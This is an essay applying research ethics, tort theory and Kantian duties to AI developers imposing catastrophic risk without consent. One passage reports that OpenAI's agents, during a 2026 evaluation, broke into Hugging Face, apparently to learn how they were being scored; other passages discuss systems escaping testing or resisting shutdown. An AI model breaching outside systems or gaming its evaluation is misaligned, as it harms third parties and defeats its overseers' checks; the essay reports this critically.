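American judges set out *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Its first principle is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Subjects must have the legal capacity to consent and be free from force, fraud, deceit and coercion. They must also know the experiment's purpose, methods and duration, and all the hazards "reasonably to be expected". Everyone who initiates or directs the experiment has a personal duty to ensure that these conditions are met, and cannot safely delegate it.

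The standard case fails this requirement because the developer asks nobody for consent. A company's terms of service would not solve this, since customers who accept them agree to use a chatbot, not to run a 5% risk of death, and they can't agree on behalf of their neighbours.

The other nine points apply even when the subjects consent. One forbids any experiment if there is reason to believe beforehand that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps" when the experimenting physicians are also subjects. This exception might cover AI developers, since a catastrophe would kill them too, but they would still need consent, just as a doctor who takes a drug first still has to ask the patient. They may not need the exception, because a 5% risk is hardly a reason to believe that people *will* die. Another point covers smaller risks, which must never exceed the humanitarian importance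 of the problem. The profit version could not meet this requirement, though the benevolent version might.

Two further points require that subjects be free to end the experiment if they feel unable to go on, and that the scientist in charge be ready to end it at any stage if continuing is likely to injure or kill them. People can stop using a chatbot, but they cannot leave a world with a superintelligence in it. The developer can stop a training run, but one danger is a system that nobody can stop. To comply, the developer would have to stop before the system reached that stage, and it may not know when that is.

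The Belmont Report rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves and to protect those who are less able to. Consent therefore requires information, comprehension and free choice. Comprehension is hard for AI developers to secure, because a warning in a prospectus informs people only if they read and understand it. When subjects cannot understand, as with young children, researchers need permission from someone who will act in the subjects' interest. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. A developer breaches this principle by rushing a launch when a slower one would be safer, even if the launch is worth the risk overall.

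### The emergency exception

American law allows some experiments on people who have not agreed. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" for emergency research. It lets doctors test a treatment for cardiac arrest, for example, on unconscious patients.

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation and unable to consent because of their condition, with no authorised representative available in time. The research must also offer them a prospect of direct benefit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires researchers to consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place, publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. According to FDA's *Guidance for Institutional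 Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*, the study also needs the agency's written authorisation before it starts. The Common Rule, a separate federal rule, allows consent to be waived only when the risk is minimal, according to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*.

A developer who agrees with Nick Bostrom that superintelligence is like risky surgery might appeal to this exception. But the developer could ask most adults for their consent, and people who never receive the cures superintelligence produces would get no direct benefit.

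Even if we overlooked both problems, the developer would still have to consult the people at risk, tell them its plans and get a regulator's permission. AI companies publish some of what they know about the dangers, and the evaluator METR does part of the work of a monitoring committee. But Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published, and training runs in the United States don't need a regulator's approval. The law requires more of a researcher testing a heart drug on a few hundred unconscious people than of a company whose staff think its future systems might kill everyone.

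Michigan State's manual says that through consultation and disclosure "in essence the community 'consents'". The manual is right to put "consents" in quotation marks, because researchers have to consult the community but the rule does not require a vote, and the patients themselves have still not agreed to anything.

### Learning by trial and error

Van de Poel thinks individual consent is the wrong test for new technologies and offers sixteen conditions instead, drawing on medical codes. Seven are about limiting harm. For example, developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and be willing to stop. The rest require that some social benefit be reasonable to expect, that responsibilities be clear, and that people be informed, have a say and be treated fairly.

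The idea behind the first group is that nobody can foresee everything a technology will do, so it is better to make small mistakes and correct them. This works fairly well for today's chatbots, but much less well for a system that might kill everyone:

| Condition | A chatbot like today's | A system that might kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can stop or change the experiment | Usually | Perhaps not once the system can resist |
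| They scale it up gradually | Yes, if they release it in stages | They can try, but a stronger system may behave differently |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | Rarely | Not at present |
| People can withdraw | Users can, though AI is becoming hard to avoid | No |
| Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | Often | No |

Van de Poel allows that stronger moral reasons can override the conditions, which he does not intend as a checklist. A developer might argue that the prospect of curing most diseases is such a reason, but it would have to override several conditions at once, including those that make trial and error safe.

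Van de Poel also warns against dwelling on "morally thrilling" but very unlikely disasters, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with that scenario, conceded that it was not very likely and that other problems with nanotechnology deserved more attention. The warning is reasonable for speculation in general, but it applies less to fears of AI catastrophe, because several of the people closest to the technology put the chance at 10% or more.

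### Trinity and Hugging Face

Olle Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's life in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first test of an atomic bomb. Beforehand, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three who studied the problem more closely agreed. But they ended their report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

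Häggström presents the test as having gone ahead despite this conclusion, but he dates the report to 1946, so the people who approved the test cannot have read its final version. The date does suggest that three physicists who knew the problem well still wanted more work on it after the bomb had gone off. Häggström notices similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. That report said that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and OpenAI released the model anyway.

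Before the Trinity test, physicists could study whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere by doing calculations about known nuclear reactions. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show whether a superintelligent system will turn on people. But secrecy kept the physicists from asking anyone outside the project about the test, whereas AI developers discuss their risk in public and could ask the public about it.

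The Trinity test was an experiment on a bomb, and the people it endangered were bystanders. Similarly, the intended subjects of an evaluation OpenAI ran in July 2026 were its own agents, whose cybersecurity skills it was testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concludes that they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

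A professional who tests a company's defences gets the company's permission first. Hugging Face had not given permission, but its defences became part of the test. OpenAI did not intend this, so on Pauline Kleingeld's account it probably did not *use* Hugging Face. But it did expose an outsider to a danger it had not accepted. The Nuremberg Code requires adequate facilities to protect the subject against "even remote possibilities" of injury, but does not mention protecting outsiders, presumably because the Nazi doctors' experiments endangered the prisoners they were performed on, not people outside the experiments.

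Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a sufficiently capable system is already dangerous during testing, so "at the test time, it may be too late". He also thinks humans could never control a superintelligence. That is much more pessimistic than most researchers' views, but his point about testing does not depend on it. If a system can escape the laboratory during testing, permission to release it may come too late to protect anyone.

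People cannot give informed consent to an AI system until someone has tested it, and if the test is dangerous, it needs their consent too. Medicine reduces this problem by starting with animals and small doses. AI developers can similarly start with weaker models and better isolation, and get outside approval before any test that could do serious damage if the model escaped.

### Giving everyone a veto

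The main objection to applying research ethics to AI is that requiring informed consent would give each person a veto over the whole project. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial while it continues with other people, but nobody can opt out of a nuclear meltdown or an AI catastrophe, so respecting one person's refusal means cancelling the project. Häggström attributes the resulting dilemma to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and technological progress stops. Without a veto, some people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent.

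This is Derek Parfit's complaint about the Veto Principle applied to engineering, and it seems right about engineering in general. One resident should not be able to stop a city from building a railway. But the complaint proves less about AI, because the technologies that made us rich did not, as far as anyone knew, carry a 5% risk of killing everyone. A veto limited to projects with a risk like that would not have blocked railways, vaccines or electricity. The only famous project it might have blocked is the atomic bomb.

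A narrower veto would still let one person deny everyone else a cure, and among eight billion people, someone would certainly refuse. Even Häggström does not insist on unanimity, and most people who raise the question want some form of collective consent instead.

### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

Nobody outside the companies has given them authority to take this risk. In November 2025 the CBS interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* reports that Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. It adds that no such board exists.

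Häggström, who asked for a solid world majority in 2026, has also called for democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the issue. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is vaguer, calling for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the statement profoundly naive about geopolitics and about earlier failed campaigns. That objection concerns the ban's chances of success and does not show that developers may proceed without asking.

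"Buy-in" is weaker than consent because a company can win people over with advertising, free products and the promise of cures without telling them much about the danger. The statement's requirement of scientific consensus partly makes up for this, since the public would be accepting something that experts already believed to be safe. In the standard case there is no such consensus, so people would have to agree to the 5% risk itself.

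American polls do not show much public support for the way AI is being developed. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign document, says that 80% of voters want humans in charge of AI, with strong oversight, and only 10% prefer fast, lightly regulated development. But respondents could not choose both human control and fast development, and some might want both.

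Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. More than half of humanity lives in Asia, so a worldwide vote might approve AI development that most Americans oppose. The vote might also fail, because people can be excited about a translation app and still refuse to risk their children's lives to develop superintelligence.

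None of these polls amounts to consent or refusal. Consent is a decision that changes what someone else may do, and pollsters don't promise respondents that their answers will change anything. Nobody appointed the thousand people in a sample to decide for everyone else, even if their answers accurately reflect what everyone thinks. No pollster quoted here asked whether people would accept a particular chance of death in return for particular benefits. Nor does concern about AI amount to refusal, since a patient can be very concerned about an operation and still choose to have it. Some opposition also has little to do with catastrophe. Yampolskiy welcomes the protests against data centres, but says the protesters agree with him "for completely different reasons", including electricity prices.

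Polls still have some moral weight. When a developer says that people would surely agree if asked, polls are evidence about whether that prediction is true. They can undermine a claim of presumed consent, though they cannot provide actual consent. American polls currently count against the developer's prediction.

A proper vote would be better than a poll, because the developer would have to obey the result. But if 60% of people voted for the gamble, the other 40% would not have consented. Some 3.2 billion people would face a risk they had rejected, and a 5% chance of killing them all comes to 160 million deaths on average. More than two billion children would also face it, most of them without a vote.

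We think that people who lose a democratic vote on taxes or a new power station usually have to accept the result, because the procedure was fair, they can campaign to reverse the decision, and there are limits to what a majority may do to them. So a majority can have the authority to impose something on a minority without its consent. Van de Poel relies on similar limits. One of the sixteen conditions is that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, but van de Poel worries that this could lead to a tyranny of the majority. Van de Poel adds that people must be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, that vulnerable people must have extra protection, and that any irreversible harm must be compensated.

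An AI catastrophe would remove most of these safeguards. The minority could not withdraw, receive compensation or win the next election. A majority vote would be far better than leaving the choice to a company, and it might be enough to authorise a system whose failures people could survive and correct. But it is much harder to see how a vote could authorise a one-in-twenty chance of killing the people who voted no.

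## Those who profit and those who bear the risk

People who voted against the gamble would also notice who stands to profit from it. If the system in the standard case works, the developer's shareholders could become enormously rich. If it kills everyone, a farmer in Malawi who has never used it dies along with them. This can make it seem that the developer is using the farmer.

That doesn't follow, because the farmer still has no part in the developer's plan. The split is more useful as evidence of the developer's maxim. A company that says it works for humanity but arranges to keep nearly all the gains has probably misdescribed its purpose.

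*Imposing Risks* (Kovner 2018) argues that putting people at risk can also amount to exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. The developer gains nothing from the farmer, but it gains from the farmer's weakness, since it would have to pay or persuade a farmer who could stop it. If it chose where to work because the people there could not object, their weakness would be part of its plan. A developer that made no such choice may still have divided the danger and the rewards unfairly, which would be a separate wrong even if it used nobody.

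### Who gains so far

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 shows how much money is involved. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the two companies' combined holding at more than $300 billion. Both also earn money by renting chips to Anthropic and reselling its models.

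Users benefit as well. More than a billion people use AI, many of them for free. But about seven billion don't, including roughly two billion who don't use the internet.

There is little sign that workers in general are getting a larger share. In the United States, workers' share of national income has fallen since 2000. AI cannot have caused most of that fall, because the fall began long before chatbots existed.

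The danger is spread much more evenly, since in the standard case everyone has the same 5% chance of death. Sven Ove Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) distinguishes three roles a person can have in relation to a risk: being exposed to it, benefiting from it and deciding about it. A founder of an AI company has all three. A paying user is exposed and benefits. The farmer, who has no internet access, is only exposed.

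### Risks that nobody imposes in return

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) judges fairness by comparing the risks people impose on one another. On this account, accident victims have a right to compensation if the risk that injured them was "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks they imposed in return. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither can claim for a collision unless the other was careless. People on the ground do nothing to endanger aircraft, so they can claim for damage from a crash even if nobody was careless.

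In an English case, a man built a reservoir on his own land, and the water burst into a neighbour's coal mine. He had to pay, though building the reservoir was legal. Fletcher thinks the case would have been decided the other way in a textile region, where mill owners had reservoirs of their own and exposed one another to the risk of flooding.

The principle behind these cases is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes the approach as based on Kantian principles. Under this principle, rival AI developers are like two aircraft in the same sky, and the farmer is like someone on the ground, because nothing the farmer does gives anyone a 5% chance of death.

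But Fletcher's principle does not entitle the farmer to stop the developer. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and compensation is then a "surrogate" for the equal security they have lost.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. In this case they give the same result as Fletcher's test, because the developer could have avoided the risk, the farmer could not, and the developer gets most of the benefit.

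Reciprocity seems too weak a test on its own. If someone gave the farmer an equally dangerous AI system, the farmer and the developer would endanger each other equally. Neither could then complain under Fletcher's test, though both would be less safe than before.

### A system that works to everyone's advantage

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when other considerations override it. If the right gives way whenever the total benefits outweigh the risk, we may endanger one person for another's gain. Requiring a net benefit for the person exposed would prohibit too much. You could forbid strangers to drive through your town, because their driving endangers you and does you no good.

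Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. You put up with my driving, and I put up with yours. The risks can be of different kinds. You may live near a factory that makes something only I use, while I live near one that makes something only you use.

An exchange can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which the upper class lives safely while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To rule this out, Hansson adds a requirement of justice. Under the resulting rule, we may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves that person better off. We therefore have to justify exposing each person, and showing that the risk is worthwhile overall isn't enough.

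The founder's exposure could easily meet the first half of this condition, but the user's might not. For someone with 40 years left, a 5% chance of immediate death removes two years of expected life, or 72 minutes a day over those 40 years. A chatbot that saved its user an hour a day would not quite make up for that, though a cure for cancer might. The farmer has gained little or nothing so far. If a future system's benefits to the farmer slightly outweighed the risk, while the founder became a billionaire, the arrangement would resemble Hansson's society with two classes.

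The legal philosopher John Oberdiek also thinks that we must justify a risk to each person who bears it. As Kenneth Simons explains in a Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*, a risk is permissible on this view if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, given what they themselves stand to gain and lose. Oberdiek adds that we must describe the risk in its gravest form, so a mining company has to consider the danger to its miners, not the lower average danger to everyone who lives in coal country.

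This may forbid too much. Amish farmers who reject modern transport, for example, bear its risks and gain nothing from it. Oberdiek replies that we should consider all activities with the same risk profile together, and that even the Amish benefit from being free to impose risks of that general kind. An AI developer cannot use this reply, because the farmers take part in no activity that has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

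Oberdiek's explanation of why risks wrong people fits AI less well. He compares a risk to a trap on a path, which takes away the option of walking there safely even if nobody steps in it. Simons answers with a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any time, but the patient's choices don't make this more likely. An AI catastrophe would be like the sponge because it would kill the farmer whether at home or in the fields, so the farmer's main complaint is about the danger of dying, not the loss of safe options.

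### Power that nobody can check

Even if the developer shared every gain equally, the farmer's life would still depend on the developer's decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that this kind of dependence can itself be wrong. On their account, people dominate others when they can impose risks at will and with impunity. "At will" means that they can act as they please, without some independent circumstance that makes doing so legitimate. "With impunity" means that they face no significant penalty and don't have to justify themselves to those affected.

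Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, among other examples, Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family "wanted to be part of their beta test". Companies had moved such tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were laxer, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company wronged the family even though the boy was unhurt, and even if the family might one day benefit from the cars.

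They disagree with Fletcher about reciprocal risks. Two drunk drivers on the same road endanger each other equally, but each still has power over the other's life. They also add to Hansson's rule the condition that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination.

Domination comes in degrees, and AI developers do not have absolute power. New York, for example, will soon be able to fine them under its RAISE Act. But the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it went public, and the farmer has no say in how New York enforces its laws.

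The account has trouble with everyday risks such as throwing a frisbee in a park, which endangers strangers who have not agreed to it. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination may count against such an act but be outweighed by other considerations. A benevolent developer could then argue that curing most diseases outweighs domination too. Maheshwari and Nyholm don't think the prospect of benefits outweighed the complaint in Chandler, but a taxi service is a much smaller benefit than a cure for cancer. They also accept that domination applies most naturally to adults, so it may not explain what is wrong with endangering the world's children.

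The three people fare as follows under these accounts:

| | Founder | Paying user | Farmer without internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposes a comparable risk on others | Yes | No | No |
| Gains from the developer's work | Potentially enormous | Useful services, perhaps cures later | Little or nothing so far |
| Has a say over the danger | Yes | Can cancel, but remains in danger | No |

Under Fletcher's approach, victims who create an excessive risk themselves lose their claim. Users help pay for the work, but one subscription adds almost nothing to the danger, so the user's complaint is nearly as strong as the farmer's on this point.

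### Sharing the danger

The developer could reply that its own staff would die too. Truthdig describes a driver who tells his passenger that he has attached a bomb to the underside of the car and that it might go off if they hit a pothole. The driver would die as well, but the passenger would still be entitled to make him stop, because only the driver has accepted the danger.

People can also share a danger without imposing it on each other. Pilots usually die when their aircraft crash, but that does not cancel the claims of people on the ground. The founder's 5% chance of death comes from the founder's own project, not from anything the farmer does.

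The reply does show that the developer's leaders have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, unless they are careless with their own lives. It also complicates the charge that they act with impunity, since they would lose everything if the gamble failed. But if it succeeded, they would face no penalty for having taken it, and they would have a fortune that the farmer lacks.

### Sharing the gains

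In the video promoting Anthropic's share sale, Dario Amodei said that AI could create "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Most of the value could go to people other than shareholders. Competition can make services cheap, and a new vaccine can save people who have never seen a computer. The farmer would then get something in return for the danger, which is the kind of exchange Hansson has in mind.

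This is mostly a hope for later, whereas the developer would expose the farmer to the danger now. Hansson's rule requires a *system* that works to people's advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that such a system can be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A developer that bound itself to supply its cures at cost everywhere would come much closer to this standard than one that expected the market to deliver them.

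Governments could also tax the profits and share them out. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that accident law should pay more attention to sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly, and such a tax would serve that aim. However, each person's share would be smaller than the totals suggest. Dividing Anthropic's entire value at its flotation among eight billion people would give each a single payment of about $188. But a system that cured diseases and ran much of the economy might be worth far more.

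Even a generous payment would leave the developer in control, and Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people may remain dominated after they receive money. They suggest that it would help to give people a say in which risks they face and a way to hold those who impose the risks to account. So sharing the profits could answer the complaint about unfairness without answering the one about consent.

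### Paying for the danger in advance

Since nobody could pay or receive compensation after extinction, a developer would have to pay it beforehand.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows why this is usually a poor substitute. Jeb, an Amish farmer, lives under a flight path and loses an arm to a falling piece of aircraft. The chance of this was one in a million, and full compensation would be $500,000. An airline could instead have paid everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance, which has the same expected value. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that his 50 cents had settled the matter.

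At the same rate, a 5% risk would cost $25,000 per person, or $200 trillion for eight billion people. That is more than the world produces in a year, and more than 130 times Anthropic's value when it went public. The sum is also too low, because $500,000 was the price of an arm, and Endörfer counts death as a harm that no payment can compensate for.

For such harms, Endörfer would generally prohibit an activity if we can expect it to kill at least one person and nobody would suffer a comparable loss from the ban. If ten million people live under flight paths and each faces a one-in-a-million risk, debris will almost certainly hit somebody. In the standard case, the AI system kills either everyone or no one, and there is a 95% chance that it hurts nobody. Endörfer's rule could therefore forbid the flights but leave the AI risk to be weighed further. This seems to be a flaw, since killing everyone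 together is no better than killing a few people separately.

Insurance also fails after extinction, because no insurer or claimant would be left. Liability for smaller accidents is more promising. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a harm that courts can compensate, the courts should add damages for the catastrophe it might have caused. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful and their insurers a reason to inspect them. But the money would go to the victims of the smaller accident, and the farmer would still face the remaining danger without having agreed to it.

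Payment also cannot justify every risk. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, provided they pay in full for any wound. This would be wrong however large the payment, because the stranger had not agreed to take the risk in exchange for money. If the developer paid the farmer $25,000 and the farmer was free to refuse both the money and the risk, the farmer's agreement would be the main justification for imposing the risk.

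### How the developer's purpose affects the division

The profit version fails on every account. The developer imposes a risk on the farmer that the farmer does not impose in return, keeps the gains, and answers to almost nobody. A government could make the division fairer by taxing the profits, but if it took nearly all of them, a developer with this maxim would have no reason to run the risk.

In the strategic version, it matters who the developer's lead makes safer. If the lead prevents a worse AI system from killing people everywhere, the farmer benefits too, and the exposure might be part of a fair arrangement. If the lead only lets one country overpower others, the farmer bears the risk and may end up less free. The same problem arises between states.

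This developer might say that the race left it no choice. Fletcher allows compulsion as an excuse, as for a taxi driver who jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman. But he notes that people who take up dangerous work such as blasting typically choose it knowing the risks, and AI developers chose their work too. Even a good excuse would not remove the farmer's right, because an excuse concerns only whether it is fair to make the developer pay.

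The benevolent version does best. It would satisfy Hansson's rule if the farmer could expect more benefit than harm from the gamble and received a fair share of the benefits. But the farmer would still impose no such risk in return, nobody could pay compensation if the gamble went wrong, and the developer would still be deciding alone. A farmer who could expect ten more years of life from the gamble might have no complaint about how the gains were divided, but could still ask what gave the developer the right to decide.

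## The duty not to use people and the duty to help them

The developer might answer the farmer that waiting harms people too. Bostrom replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes, and that advanced AI might save many of them.

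The most serious defence of taking the risk is that people would die during a delay whom AI could have saved. About 170,000 people die each day. That comes to about seven million in six weeks, which is how long Anthropic said it would delay training its next model, and about 62 million in a year. The 5% risk in the standard case comes to 400 million deaths on average, or roughly six and a half years of ordinary deaths. If AI would prevent every death from the day of its launch, and a delay would make it perfectly safe, then a delay of more than six and a half years would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If AI could prevent only one death in ten, the delay could last about 64 years before that happened.

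Kant thinks the duty to help people and the duty not to use them merely as means bind us in different ways, so he would not settle the matter by comparing these totals.

### Perfect and imperfect duties

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant distinguishes perfect duties, which forbid or require specific acts, from imperfect duties, which require us to adopt an end. A perfect duty allows no exception just because we would like one. Kant gives an example of each kind of duty, to oneself and to others:

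| | To oneself | To others |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Not to kill oneself to escape misery | Not to borrow money on a false promise |
| Imperfect | To develop one's talents | To help people in need |

Kant first asks whether everyone could follow the opposite maxim. If everyone who needed money made false promises to get it, nobody would believe them, so nobody could get money this way. A world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but Kant thinks nobody could will it, because everyone sometimes needs help.

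Kant then applies the formula of humanity to the same examples. The person who commits suicide uses their own person merely as a means to a bearable life while it lasts, and the borrower uses the lender merely as a means. (Kant leaves aside risking one's life to preserve it, the case closest to Bostrom's risky surgery.) The other two people use nobody. But treating people as ends, Kant says, requires more than leaving them alone. Humanity could survive if nobody helped anyone and nobody intentionally took anything away from anyone's happiness, but I must also make other people's ends my own, as far as possible.

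According to the Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties*, breaching a perfect duty treats humanity as a mere means, while breaching an imperfect one fails to treat it as an end. Allen Wood thinks that the words "merely as a means" add nothing to the formula and that scholars make far too much of them. Kleingeld replies that Kant's division of his four examples would then make no sense, since the people in all four fail to promote humanity as an end but only two of them use it merely as a means.

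Imperfect duties leave us some latitude. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, a translation of the introduction to the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant explains that the moral law requires us to adopt the end of helping others but cannot specify "how and how much" we should do. We do not have to give up our own true needs to do so. Latitude lets us limit one duty by another, as when we help our parents before our neighbours, but it does not let us excuse ourselves whenever we like. Kant Lexicon notes that scholars disagree about whether imperfect duties also allow exceptions for mere inclination.

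The two kinds of duty also differ in what other people may demand. As Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, duties of love, which include helping, give nobody a right to compel us. A cancer patient may hope that a company will build an AI system that finds a cure, but cannot demand it the way a lender can demand repayment.

### The standard Kantian answer

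A Kantian can use this distinction to answer the developer:

1. The duty to help people is a duty to make their happiness one's end.
2. We may pursue that end only by permissible means.
3. Using people merely as means is never permissible.
4. Imposing a catastrophe risk uses people merely as means.
5. So nobody may impose a catastrophe risk in order to help people.

Kant states the second premise almost outright in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). We must first judge an act by the moral law, and only then direct it to other people's happiness, so promoting their happiness is a duty "only conditionally". For example, a surgeon may not steal a kidney to save a dying patient. Kant also describes helping as giving up part of *one's own* welfare, whereas a developer that endangers the farmer to cure the sick is risking the farmer's.

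Kant would deny that people who delay AI use the sick merely as means, although the developer might argue that they do, because they sacrifice the sick for everyone else's safety. Kant's example of someone who refuses to help is a comfortable man who thinks other people's hardships are none of his business. The man wants nothing from the people he refuses and would get on just as well if they did not exist, so he fails them without using them. Similarly, a government that pauses AI doesn't need anyone to die of cancer, and its plan would work just as well if someone found a cure next week.

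### Testing the answer

But the same reasoning implies that the developer does not use the farmer, because it needs nothing from the farmer. The fourth premise is then false for most of the people at risk, and the argument applies only to people whom the developer does use.

A Kantian could repair the argument by saying that reckless endangerment breaches a perfect duty whether or not it uses anyone. The *Groundwork* gives no example of such a duty, but it offers some support for the idea. Kant describes a man who refuses to help others but says he will not take anything from them either. Kant thinks the human race would do better if everyone were like this man than if people praised kindness and sometimes practised it, but violated one another's rights when they could. A developer that creates a danger does something this man would not. The weak point is the word "intentionally", since the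 developer does not intend to take anyone's life. But someone who bets your savings without asking has already taken something from you, even if the bet pays off.

If the repair fails, the developer's only possible fault is failing to treat the people at risk as ends. Both sides can then appeal to the duty to treat people as ends. A patient dying of cancer is as much an end as the farmer is, so we must also give weight to the patient's wish to live. The formula of humanity does not specify how to weigh one person's safety against another's cure.

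The two claims still seem unequal. The developer may choose how and when to help the sick. The farmer asks only that the developer not endanger the family, and there is just one way to comply. Kant also lets people decide for themselves what belongs to their happiness, so a developer that claims to act for the farmer's benefit has to go by the farmer's view of what a benefit is.

But the latitude in the duty to help has limits. Someone who walks past a drowning child cannot excuse it by saying they gave to charity last week, and a developer might say that 170,000 deaths a day are a permanent emergency of the same kind. If so, everyone has a duty to respond, and it would be odd if that duty required gambling with everyone's life before treating people who are dying of diseases that existing medicines can cure.

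The developer has a better point about bans. A government that bans AI research stops someone else from helping the sick, which is usually worse than refusing to help them itself. It would be terrible to lock up a lifeguard while a swimmer drowned, but we may stop a lifeguard from driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers to reach the swimmer. Whether a ban wrongs the sick therefore depends on whether the developer was entitled to take the risk.

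### The inquisitor's conscience

People on both sides may be unsure who is right. Kant has a rule for such uncertainty that he thinks needs no proof: "one ought to hazard nothing that may be wrong". He rejects probabilism, the view that we may do something as long as we think it may well be right.

Kant's example is an inquisitor who condemns a heretic, otherwise a good citizen, to death. The inquisitor firmly believes that God permits or even commands this, but he knows of the command only through documents that fallible people handed down and interpreted. Kant says it is certain that killing someone for their faith is wrong unless God has ordered it. The inquisitor therefore risks doing a terrible wrong by acting on a belief he cannot be sure of, and his sincerity does not excuse him.

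A benevolent developer is in a similar position if it accepts that gambling with other people's lives is normally wrong but believes it has a special reason to make an exception, such as a forecast that AI will cure most diseases or that a rival will otherwise build something worse. These forecasts are hardly more reliable than the inquisitor's documents.

Kant's rule concerns the risk of doing *wrong*, not the risk of doing harm. A surgeon may know that one in 20 patients dies during an operation and still be certain that it is right to operate on a patient who has agreed. A developer breaks the rule by going ahead while unsure whether it is entitled to impose the danger. It could also fail by never seriously asking, since Kant describes conscience as a check on whether we have judged our actions carefully (in another translation, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*).

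The rule might seem to count against delay too, because letting people die may also be wrong. Kant partly answers this by saying that we need to know only that the action we propose to perform is not wrong, not whether every possible action is right or wrong. So a developer that holds back has to be sure that holding back is permissible, but doesn't have to prove that launching would have been wrong. It can be fairly sure of this if it still means to help, because the duty to help allows latitude.

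This answer works less well for a government, because a ban is also an action. If the government is equally unsure whether it may ban AI and whether it may permit it, whatever it does seems wrong under the rule. The inquisitor's case suggests comparing how certain the two duties are. He should follow the clear duty not to kill rather than a command that may never have existed. Similarly, we can be surer that it is wrong to endanger billions of people without their agreement than that anyone has a duty to build a particular machine. That supports a temporary ban, but gives much less support to a permanent one, especially if the people who impose it don't care what happens to the sick.

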